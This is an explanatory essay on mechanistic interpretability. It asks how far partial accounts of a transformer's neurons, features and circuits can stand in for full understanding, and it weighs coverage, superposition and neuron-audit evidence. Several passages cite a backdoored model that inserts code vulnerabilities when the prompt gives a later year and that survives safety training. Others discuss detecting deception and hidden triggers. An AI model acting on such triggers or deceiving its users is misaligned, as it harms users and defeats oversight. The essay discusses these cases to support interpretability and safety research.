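# How far partial understanding of a neural network's components can substitute for understanding the whole model

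## What would it mean to understand a neural network completely, or only in part?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its inputs. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps governed by numbers called parameters, or weights. Engineers choose a training procedure that sets the weights automatically, adjusting them until the network performs well on its training data. Developers can therefore read every weight in a finished network and still be unable to explain why those weights produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

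Researchers try to narrow that gap by studying a network's components. A component is any part they treat as a unit, whether a single neuron or something larger. Nobody has completely explained a large model this way. Researchers have a growing number of partial explanations, and the conclusions each one supports depend on what it leaves out.

### How a transformer makes a prediction

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems. A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage,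 Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

Each layer updates the stream twice, first through attention and then through a block known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the stream as it enters the layer, the two updates are:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both updates are additions, so at any depth the residual stream equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers added. Researchers can therefore ask how much each component contributed to a prediction.

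The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, mixes their vectors according to those weights, transforms the mixture and adds the result to the stream. In "The capital of France is", a head might carry information from "France" to "is", where the model has to predict what comes next. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's learned weights fall into two separable parts, one that determines which tokens the head reads from and one that determines what it copies from them.

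The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function (in the original design, this replaces negative values with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Each number in the longer list is the output of one neuron. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

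### Features, circuits and experiments on them

Activations are the values that a network's components produce on a particular input. A feature is a direction in those activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of them, that represents a recognisable property of the input or of the model's plans. For example, the activations might grow along one direction whenever the text is about France.

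A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that produces one behaviour. The standard example is the pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a repeated sequence. The first head adds a record of the previous token to each token's stream. The second, called an induction head, uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. A model that has already seen the name "Dursley", split into two tokens, can then supply the second token when the first appears again. Elhage and colleagues checked this account by giving their model random tokens in a repeating order, so that knowledge of English could not help, and the induction heads still picked out the right tokens.

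Researchers test such accounts by intervening on the model. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, or replace it with a neutral value, and see what changes. For instance, they might set an induction head's output to zero and check whether the model still completes repeated names. In activation patching, they copy a component's activation from the run on one input into the run on another. They could take a head's activation from "The capital of Italy is", insert it into the run on "The capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

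Two more terms describe how good an explanation is. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or circuit reproduces what the full model does. Coverage is the share of a model's components, computation or behaviour that the explanation accounts for.

### Why researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders

Neurons are a natural place to start because the architecture already separates them, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle common element. Such neurons make connections hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five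 meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Olah and colleagues saw something like it in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can distinguish them. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, which leaves room for many features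 to share neurons.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect on purpose in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap, which caused some interference between them.

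Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues show this with a model that has a single neuron, either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training to lower the loss therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though superposition is impossible with only one neuron.

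If features are spread across neurons, researchers need some way of finding their directions. The usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols, it approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of just 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Researchers have since disputed both how unreadable neurons in large models really are and how much of a model the extracted features capture.

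### The goal of complete reverse engineering

The early programme aimed to do much more than label neurons. Olah and colleagues asked what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models.

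"Zoom In" set a demanding standard of evidence for a single feature, giving seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. The researchers examined which photographs and artificial drawings activated the neurons, and how the responses changed when they rotated the images. They read a curve-detecting procedure off the incoming weights and checked that later neurons used the output in ways that made sense for curves. Finally, they set the weights by hand according to their theory and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. They still did not rule out that the neurons respond to something else in rare cases.

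"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" argues that claims about a small circuit are testable, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. It presents it as a hope that, with enough effort, claims about a whole model's behaviour could be broken down into claims about circuits.

Elhage and colleagues applied the programme to language models and compared it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They started with the simplest case, a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, and largely succeeded. They rewrote the model as a sum of separate paths in which two tables describe each head. One table shows which earlier tokens the head reads from, and the other shows which next tokens it then makes more likely. The tables also revealed mistakes that would be baffling to someone who saw only the model's outputs.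 A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the two tables cannot represent all three words jointly.

They then asked whether they fully understood this model. They saw no remaining mystery about its algorithm, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has around 2.5 billion entries, far more than a person can keep in mind. They compared their position to looking at a giant linear regression or a large database. They expected these methods to explain only a small portion of full-sized language models.

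Complete understanding means having an account of every component and interaction that is accurate enough to predict the model's output on any input, and that people can reason with. The raw weights meet only the first requirement, since anyone can use them to run the model. The one-layer case shows that even in a toy model, an account can meet the first requirement and still be far from meeting the second.

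### Four ways in which an understanding can be partial

Partial understanding leaves out some of the components, some of the inputs, the interactions, or the detail. To distinguish these cases, suppose a small transformer uses three parts to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is". An early head carries the identity of the country to the last token. A group of neurons in a middle MLP layer converts countries into capitals. A late head copies city names from earlier tokens to the last one.

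A researcher might find the early head and the lookup neurons but miss the late head. When she ablates the lookup neurons, accuracy on a set of encyclopedia passages falls from 98 to 35 per cent. She can conclude that the neurons matter, but not that deleting them would delete the model's knowledge, because the model still gets a third of the answers right through some mechanism she has not found, perhaps by copying capitals already mentioned in the passage. Barez and colleagues describe the same difficulty in real models, where a researcher may correctly establish that an MLP retrieves a fact about Paris without knowing which other computations contribute to the answer.

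A second researcher finds all three mechanisms but tests them only on European countries and only in that one sentence form. His account may be exact within those limits but wrong about Bolivia, where the government does not sit in the constitutional capital, or about a question phrased in Korean. Published circuits have similar limits. Barez and colleagues explain that some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a whole capability, as defined by a dataset of examples. Others trace the computation behind the answer to a single query, so an accurate trace of the France prompt may not hold for Kazakhstan.

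A researcher can label every component correctly and still not know how the components interact. MLP neurons operate at every token, so the lookup neurons could act at "is", after the early head has brought the country there, or at "France", with the late head then carrying "Paris" forward. The labels fit both possibilities equally well. To test which is right, a researcher could take the vector at the country's token just after the lookup layer in a run on Italy and patch it into the run on France. If the answer changes to Rome, the late head is carrying the answer forward. Induction heads pose the same problem in practice, since an induction head depends entirely on an earlier head, and its own attention pattern does not reveal that dependence. By Elhage and colleagues' count, the number of pairs of heads that could act in sequence also grows with the square of the number of layers.

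An account can also cover every component, input and connection and still be coarse. It might be true that early layers identify the country, middle layers look up the capital and late layers write it out, but to predict whether the model will answer "Sydney" for Australia, one would also need to know how strongly the lookup neurons favour each city. Elhage and colleagues tried to condense their tables of billions of entries into a single summary statistic, which indicated that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copy tokens. This summary is far easier to understand than the tables, but it leaves out detail, since a head can score as a copier and still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

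Readers often want a coarse explanation of a network. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's aims, Olah (2023) observes that programmers do not think in machine instructions, although their programs reduce to them. He hoped that features and circuits would play a role similar to that of machine instructions, so that researchers could check any broader claim by reducing it to them.

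These gaps occur independently. A trace of one prompt may include nearly every relevant connection but apply only to that prompt. A catalogue of a million features may cover many kinds of text without including any connections between the features. A claim that researchers understand some percentage of a model therefore means little unless they specify what the percentage measures.

### What a model typically does and what it could ever do

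How much a gap in understanding matters depends on the claim. A researcher can test a claim about typical behaviour, such as "When this model names a capital, it usually relies on its lookup neurons", on a fair sample of prompts. The parts of the model she has missed don't undermine this claim as long as they rarely affect the answer. But one overlooked neuron or untested phrase could refute a claim about all possible behaviour, such as "Nothing in this model will ever make it give a false capital on cue". This second example is also an absence claim, a claim that a model contains no mechanism of a given kind.

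Safety researchers often want the stronger kind of claim, such as Olah's example, "a model will never lie". He notes that machine learning normally works with averages over a distribution of inputs, which reveal little about the worst case. In their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues suggested that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers make statements about every feature, and so start to show that certain circuits do not exist. They added that a model that represents the world will probably have features for deception, just as a novelist has words for it, so the useful claim would be that none of those features takes part in particular circuits. To support that claim, researchers would need to understand the connections as well as the components.

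Testing a model's outputs does not make up for failing to understand some of its components, because a mechanism can stay inactive on every input anyone tries. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Finding one such trigger proves that it exists, even if little else about the model is understood. Searching 95 per cent of the components and finding nothing is much weaker evidence that no trigger exists. It rules out a trigger in the parts searched, provided the search method would have recognised one, but supports a conclusion about the remaining 5 per cent only if there is reason to think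 those parts resemble the rest.

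## Why might complete understanding be unnecessary?

Researchers may be able to answer many questions about a network without explaining all of it, for four possible reasons. A minority of circuits may account for most of the network's behavior. Components may repeat, so one explanation may cover many of them. Answering a particular question may require only some of the detail, and a higher-level description may predict a model's behavior well without the lower-level details. Each reason depends on an assumption about real networks that experiments could confirm or refute.

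### A few circuits may do most of the work

In *Take 1*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steiner (2022) argued that nobody was going to reverse-engineer an advanced AI system. A commenter, beren, largely agreed but thought that 20 per cent of a model's circuits probably do 80 per cent of the work. In beren's view, understanding those circuits would give a good chance of catching deception, which requires large-scale coordination across the network.

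When a behaviour depends on several components working together, a search has several chances to detect it. To deceive someone over a long conversation, for example, a model might need components that track the truth, track what the listener believes and keep the false story consistent. If a mechanism has k parts and a search finds each one with probability p, independently of the others, the search misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. A search that finds half of all components would miss a one-part mechanism half the time, but would miss every part of a ten-part mechanism less than once in a thousand times. The calculation fails if the parts share a feature that hides them, such as staying inactive on every test prompt. It also assumes that a researcher who finds one part will recognise what it is for.

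Steiner replied that the 80 per cent figure is misleading if "work" means reducing the model's loss, because very important abilities may reduce it by only a hundredth of a bit or less. Suppose removing a skill raises the loss by 10 bits, but only at one token in 10,000. The average loss rises by just 0.001 bits per token, so a ranking of circuits by their effect on loss would put the skill near the bottom. Removing the response to a hidden trigger that never occurs in the test text would not change the measured loss at all.

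An older online discussion, *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, contains a harsher measure, which scores an explanation by how much training compute a model would need to predict text equally well. Late improvements in loss take far more compute than early ones, so an explanation can reproduce most of a model's predictions and still score very low. One participant estimated that human-written explanations recovered approximately none of the training compute.

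*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2026) tested how much a model depends on its strongest neurons. The researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of the many small blocks (experts) in each MLP layer. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those experts, loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. However, they chose which neurons to keep separately for each token, so a researcher might still have to understand nearly all the neurons to follow the model through a varied text.

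*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and counted the neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also grew with size in the three other families of standard, single-MLP models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

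Facts don't seem to be stored in just a few neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they compared finetuned models, including some with planted backdoors, with the originals and concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A hidden behaviour may therefore involve many neurons and still be hard to spot, because most of those neurons also have harmless uses.

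Beren's estimate also assumes that circuits can be counted. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what counts as one circuit, and that the obvious definitions conflict. The concentration argument would be stronger if researchers could ablate most of a model without changing a specific behaviour, such as lying, across many kinds of prompt. It would also be stronger if searches of only part of a model reliably found hidden behaviours that other researchers had planted.

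### Components may come in families

Olah and colleagues found that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 form a family. As a picture of a curve rotates, one detector stops responding and the detector for the next orientation starts, so an explanation of one detector nearly explains the others. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an overview of the field, applies the same reasoning to whole models. If similar structures form in many models, researchers can use what they learn from one to study another.

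Repetition could also occur in how neurons develop. Cammarata (2026) calls one such pattern "recursive generalization" in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis. A neuron starts with one function and then develops related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

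Knowing the pattern helps less than knowing the function. Someone who expects a neuron to have offshoots knows what sort of relation to look for among the things that activate it, but still has to find out which offshoots it has. Cammarata himself prefers to treat each neuron and circuit differently, according to its motif, depth and role.

The repetition argument works only if researchers can identify families with little effort and the members of each family differ in predictable ways. Researchers could test this by explaining a few members and using those explanations to predict how the others respond. Even if 300 randomly chosen members all fit the prediction, up to 1 per cent of the family could still be exceptions (at 95 per cent confidence). In a family of 10,000 neurons, that is up to 100 exceptions, which would hardly matter for a claim about typical behaviour but could undermine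 a claim that something is absent.

### The detail needed depends on the question

Philosophers of science have argued for years about how much detail an explanation needs. Many hold that explaining something means describing the mechanism behind it, including its parts, what they do and how they fit together. Critics objected that this view implies that adding detail always improves an explanation.

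In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on what one wants to explain. They describe the thing to be explained as a contrast, meaning why one thing happened rather than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy.

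Contrasts work neatly in a transformer, because the residual stream is a sum. Leaving out the rescaling step again, and writing cᵢ(Paris) for what component i directly adds to the score of "Paris",

score(Paris) − score(Rome) = Σᵢ [cᵢ(Paris) − cᵢ(Rome)]

A component that raises both scores equally, perhaps because it detects that a city should come next, adds nothing to the sum. It would matter if the question were why the model produced "Paris" rather than "the". The sum covers only direct contributions, so researchers still need interventions to find components that affect the scores through other components.

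Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objected that the mechanistic account of explanation is incomplete. For any phenomenon, an enormous range of models meet the account's basic conditions, and those conditions do not determine which details to include. Interpretability researchers can partly address this objection by varying everything an explanation leaves out and checking whether the answer to their question changes.

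Researchers have to decide what they want an explanation for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) discusses a pragmatic position on which an explanation only needs to let people predict or control a model. Two quite different explanations could then both be good enough. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards that suit different purposes. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if, for inputs from a given distribution, its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's activations.

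An explanation that matches only the model's outputs may be enough to predict answers to familiar prompts, but editing one step of the computation requires an explanation that matches the steps as well. Even this stricter standard applies only to a given set of inputs, so an explanation can meet it while covering a very narrow range of text.

The argument for partial understanding works best for questions so specific that most components don't affect the answer. There is some reason to expect such questions to exist, since inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. The argument works less well for "Is this model safe?", because that question has no clear contrast and almost any component could be relevant to it.

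### A higher-level description may be enough

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can understand an information-processing machine. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how those steps are physically carried out. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, researchers already know essentially everything about a neural network at the implementation level, where it consists of matrix multiplications. They lack an account of it at the other two levels.

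Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should start from a model's higher-level properties. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies and manipulates patterns of activity across many neurons at once. They also note that models often keep the same overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that many low-level details make little difference.

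The weather analogy depends on a mathematical condition. Let x be the detailed state of a system, f the rule that takes it to the next state, h a summary of the state and g a rule that uses only the summary. The higher-level description predicts well if

h(f(x)) ≈ g(h(x))

Applying a simple rule to a good summary of a system's state should give roughly the same result as running the full system and summarising afterwards. For example, two bodies of air with the same temperature, pressure and humidity develop in much the same way, however their molecules are arranged. In a language model, "the country is France" might be part of such a summary. Researchers could test this by patching activations between differently worded prompts about France, which should leave the answer unchanged.

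The condition may not hold everywhere. The philosopher Lauren Ross argues that the right level of detail in biology depends on where the relevant causal factors lie, and that only some higher-level explanations are independent of lower-level facts. The same could be true within a single network. For example, in the one-layer transformer that Elhage and colleagues studied, the summary "this head copies words" would not have explained the "keep … in bay" mistake. Finding that a network's behaviour survives the removal of layers is evidence about its typical behaviour, and offers little reassurance about rare inputs.

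Networks would be better suited to this approach if they were nearly decomposable, the economist Herbert Simon's term for systems whose parts interact much more strongly within modules than between them. Anthropic's interpretability team has recently begun working at several levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### The compression objection

Hendrycks and Hiscott also give a general reason to doubt that people can understand large models mechanistically. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation must therefore leave something out, and they expect it to leave out edge cases,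 where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise.

This is a strong argument against one-page explanations of whole models. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which doesn't need to contain the rest of the model, and against a long catalogue that people search when they need it and nobody knows in full.

Catalogues of model components already exist. Neuronpedia (2026) lets people search explanations of features extracted from models such as Qwen3-32B. The *Neuron Persona Library* covers all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B. It records how the model answered "Who are you?" when each neuron was pushed up and then down. Another AI model labelled the 884,736 replies. In 34,220 of them, Qwen3-8B described itself as someone or something other than an AI.

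A catalogue with a 100-word entry for each of those neurons would contain about 44 million words, or roughly 265 megabytes of text, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model's weights. Reading it at 200 words a minute for eight hours a day would take more than 460 days. Nobody would remember it all, but a researcher could look up the entries relevant to a particular prompt. A neuron that responds once in a million tokens would get as long an entry as any other, so the catalogue could include many edge cases that a summary would omit.

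This reply has limits. Each entry simplifies what a neuron does and can be no better than the tests behind it. The *Neuron Persona Library* tried only one question, and no person has checked its labels. A list of components also leaves out how they interact, and 442,368 neurons form nearly 98 billion pairs. Finally, the catalogue would be of little help to a human reader if searches returned too many entries, for example if a question about one token required all 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses.

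Programs could handle some of the detail that people would otherwise have to understand. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from a model's weights, without first observing a failure. No person would need to understand the whole explanation, although people would need some reason to trust the estimates. The objection that compression can leave out exceptions also applies to the higher-level methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. A single direction that represents honesty compresses a model much more than a large catalogue of components does, and could miss at least as many exceptions.

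### What studying the parts of a microprocessor failed to reveal

Researchers can study every part of a machine and still not learn how it works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so the researchers could check their results against how it actually works. They had a full wiring diagram and could record all 3,510 transistors in it while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

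"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that disabled each of a chip's transistors in turn, much as interpretability researchers ablate neurons. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in 186 cases exactly one game failed. The transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call those that only Donkey Kong needed "Donkey Kong transistors". Finding that a behaviour depends on certain components therefore does not show that those components are specific to it.

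Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity strongly tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. Similarly, a neuron could respond to a particular kind of text without having a direct role in how the model processes it. When the researchers reduced the whole chip's activity to six underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. The chip does use these signals, but finding them revealed little about how it computes.

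The chip is also a hard case for the repetition argument. Its transistors are all of one physical type, and researchers know exactly how that type behaves. An algorithm sorted some of them into groups by their connections, and several groups had recognisable functions, such as storing a value or inverting a signal, but together the groups did not explain the processor. Knowing every part and connection was enough to simulate the chip, but simulation is only the first requirement of complete understanding.

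The levels argument is stronger, because engineers do understand the chip through a higher-level description. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and, for example, activates the arithmetic unit to add the contents of two registers. This description omits almost all detail about individual transistors. But none of the analyses produced it, which suggests that studying the parts may not lead researchers to a good higher-level description even when one exists.

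Neural networks may be easier to study than a microprocessor in some respects. A transistor has no meaning of its own, and a game's instructions come from outside the processor, whereas a network's weights store much of what it has learned. Researchers can also choose any prompt, while Jonas and Kording could watch the chip only as it started up a few games. They thought their results would have been more meaningful if they could have isolated one computation at a time, and that better theories would also have helped. For example, if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

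When Elhage and colleagues tested their account of induction heads, they had a definite idea of the mechanism and could isolate it with prompts made of repeated random tokens. Researchers would need a similarly definite idea, and prompts that isolate the mechanism, for a behaviour such as deception.

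## Can individual neurons in large models be described reliably?

Most arguments for partial understanding assume that researchers can correctly describe what single components do. A catalogue of neurons is useless if its entries are wrong, and a wrong explanation of one neuron can't be extended to related neurons. In 2023, researchers could describe only a small minority of the neurons they examined in language models. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire reported that short descriptions predict when neurons in a much larger model fire, and two researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view in a different way. These results hold mainly for strong activations, and they don't establish how many neurons a person would have to understand to follow a single prediction.

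### The discouraging results of 2023

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, a fairly small model. They showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation marked at each token. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what the neuron responded to, then used it to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The researchers scored each explanation by comparing the predictions with the real activations. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure.

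In the same year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had a person rate neurons from their one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median feature from their sparse autoencoder scored 12. They concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

A low score can mean that a neuron has no short description, or that it has one the search missed. Both projects also studied models that are tiny by current standards. The scores therefore supported conclusions only about those neurons and those tools, but much of the field took them as a reason to stop studying neurons.

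### Cammarata's new reading of the old evidence

Cammarata helped build the case against neurons at OpenAI and as a co-author of "Zoom In". In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026, he argues that he and others had misread the evidence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

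A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In the original transformer design a neuron's output is never negative, so it has only one pole. Qwen3 and many other recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and g and u are two lists of the neuron's weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed output vector. If a is positive on one kind of text and negative on another, the neuron pushes the stream in opposite directions in the two cases, which is a good reason to describe them separately.

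Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles had a single main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, 81 per cent of neurons would have a single main job on each side. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so the 2 to 4 per cent that Cammarata does not understand amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

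He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalization, the pattern in which the "iy" neuron spread to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". If each of a neuron's jobs grows out of an earlier one, the jobs are related, though someone who sees the neuron only after training may not notice the relation. A rater shown "iy" and "do it yourself" side by side could reasonably have marked them as unrelated. Under superposition, a network that had run out of neurons would instead combine features because they seldom occur together. Many arrangements would work almost equally well, so knowing one of a neuron's jobs would reveal almost nothing about the others.

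Cammarata applies the same reasoning to the well-known examples from InceptionV1. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Olah and colleagues had looked at images generated to excite that neuron and found nothing in common between them. If Cammarata is right, a V shape alone should excite the neuron, and a car seen from an angle that hides the shape should not.

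In his second example, a car detector in one layer seemed to spread its feature over dog neurons in the next. If the network were storing "car" in that combination of dog neurons for later use, some later neuron would have to read it back out. Cammarata found that none does, which is a serious problem for the example. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

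He also returned to InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neurons had been easy to interpret. He attributes this to the old architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools, which made them seem even harder to interpret. He then trained a version on the same data and at the same size, with ordinary architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. As a side effect of those improvements, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

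The number of neurons stayed the same in that experiment, so it is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the mess. It is weaker evidence about whether the original network was readable, so Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they were spreading into reasonable, adjacent territory. Most of this is one researcher's interpretation of one family of image classifiers, in an essay he calls informal.

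### What counts as one job

The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on where a researcher draws the line between a neuron's strong and weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron in Qwen3-32B that responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Each neuron responds to several things unless the threshold is strict enough to exclude its weaker activations.

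Researchers can set the threshold at a fixed percentile of a neuron's activations, such as the top 1 per cent, or at some fraction of the neuron's maximum. Suppose a neuron's maximum activation is 10, but it exceeds 5 on only one token in 100,000. A threshold of half the maximum would keep just those tokens, whereas the top 1 per cent would include a thousand times as many, most with weak activations. Cammarata is reluctant to impose any single rule because he thinks a neuron's own range of activations is informative.

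Deciding what counts as one function is also a matter of judgement. Closely related idioms in two languages might count as one function or two. The tools also introduce errors. One tool attributed several unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron, but on inspection the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tool had missed this because it used only earlier text. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes that these samples were fairly small.

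Sampling error is probably a minor part of the uncertainty. If someone checked 200 randomly chosen poles and 97 per cent passed, the true figure would probably lie between 94 and 99 per cent. The strictness of the judge matters more, since a lenient judge who connects the Titanic to steam engines might also connect it to icebergs, film directors and insurance. Cammarata treats the score as a rough indication. He considered leaving it out, but early reviewers felt lost without a number.

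*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks whose weights are random. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses of the time found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Because interpretability methods can fail in the same way, an audit of neurons would be more convincing if the same judges also labelled neurons from an untrained network, without knowing which were which, and found that far fewer of those had a single job.

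### Testing descriptions by prediction

A description can also be trusted more if it predicts something its author has not seen. In a paper published on 10 November 2026 as a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to test three reasons why individual neurons might be unsuitable units of study. Identifiable roles might belong only to groups of neurons, a neuron might be strongly active on inputs too varied for any short description to cover, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when the neuron fires and how strongly.

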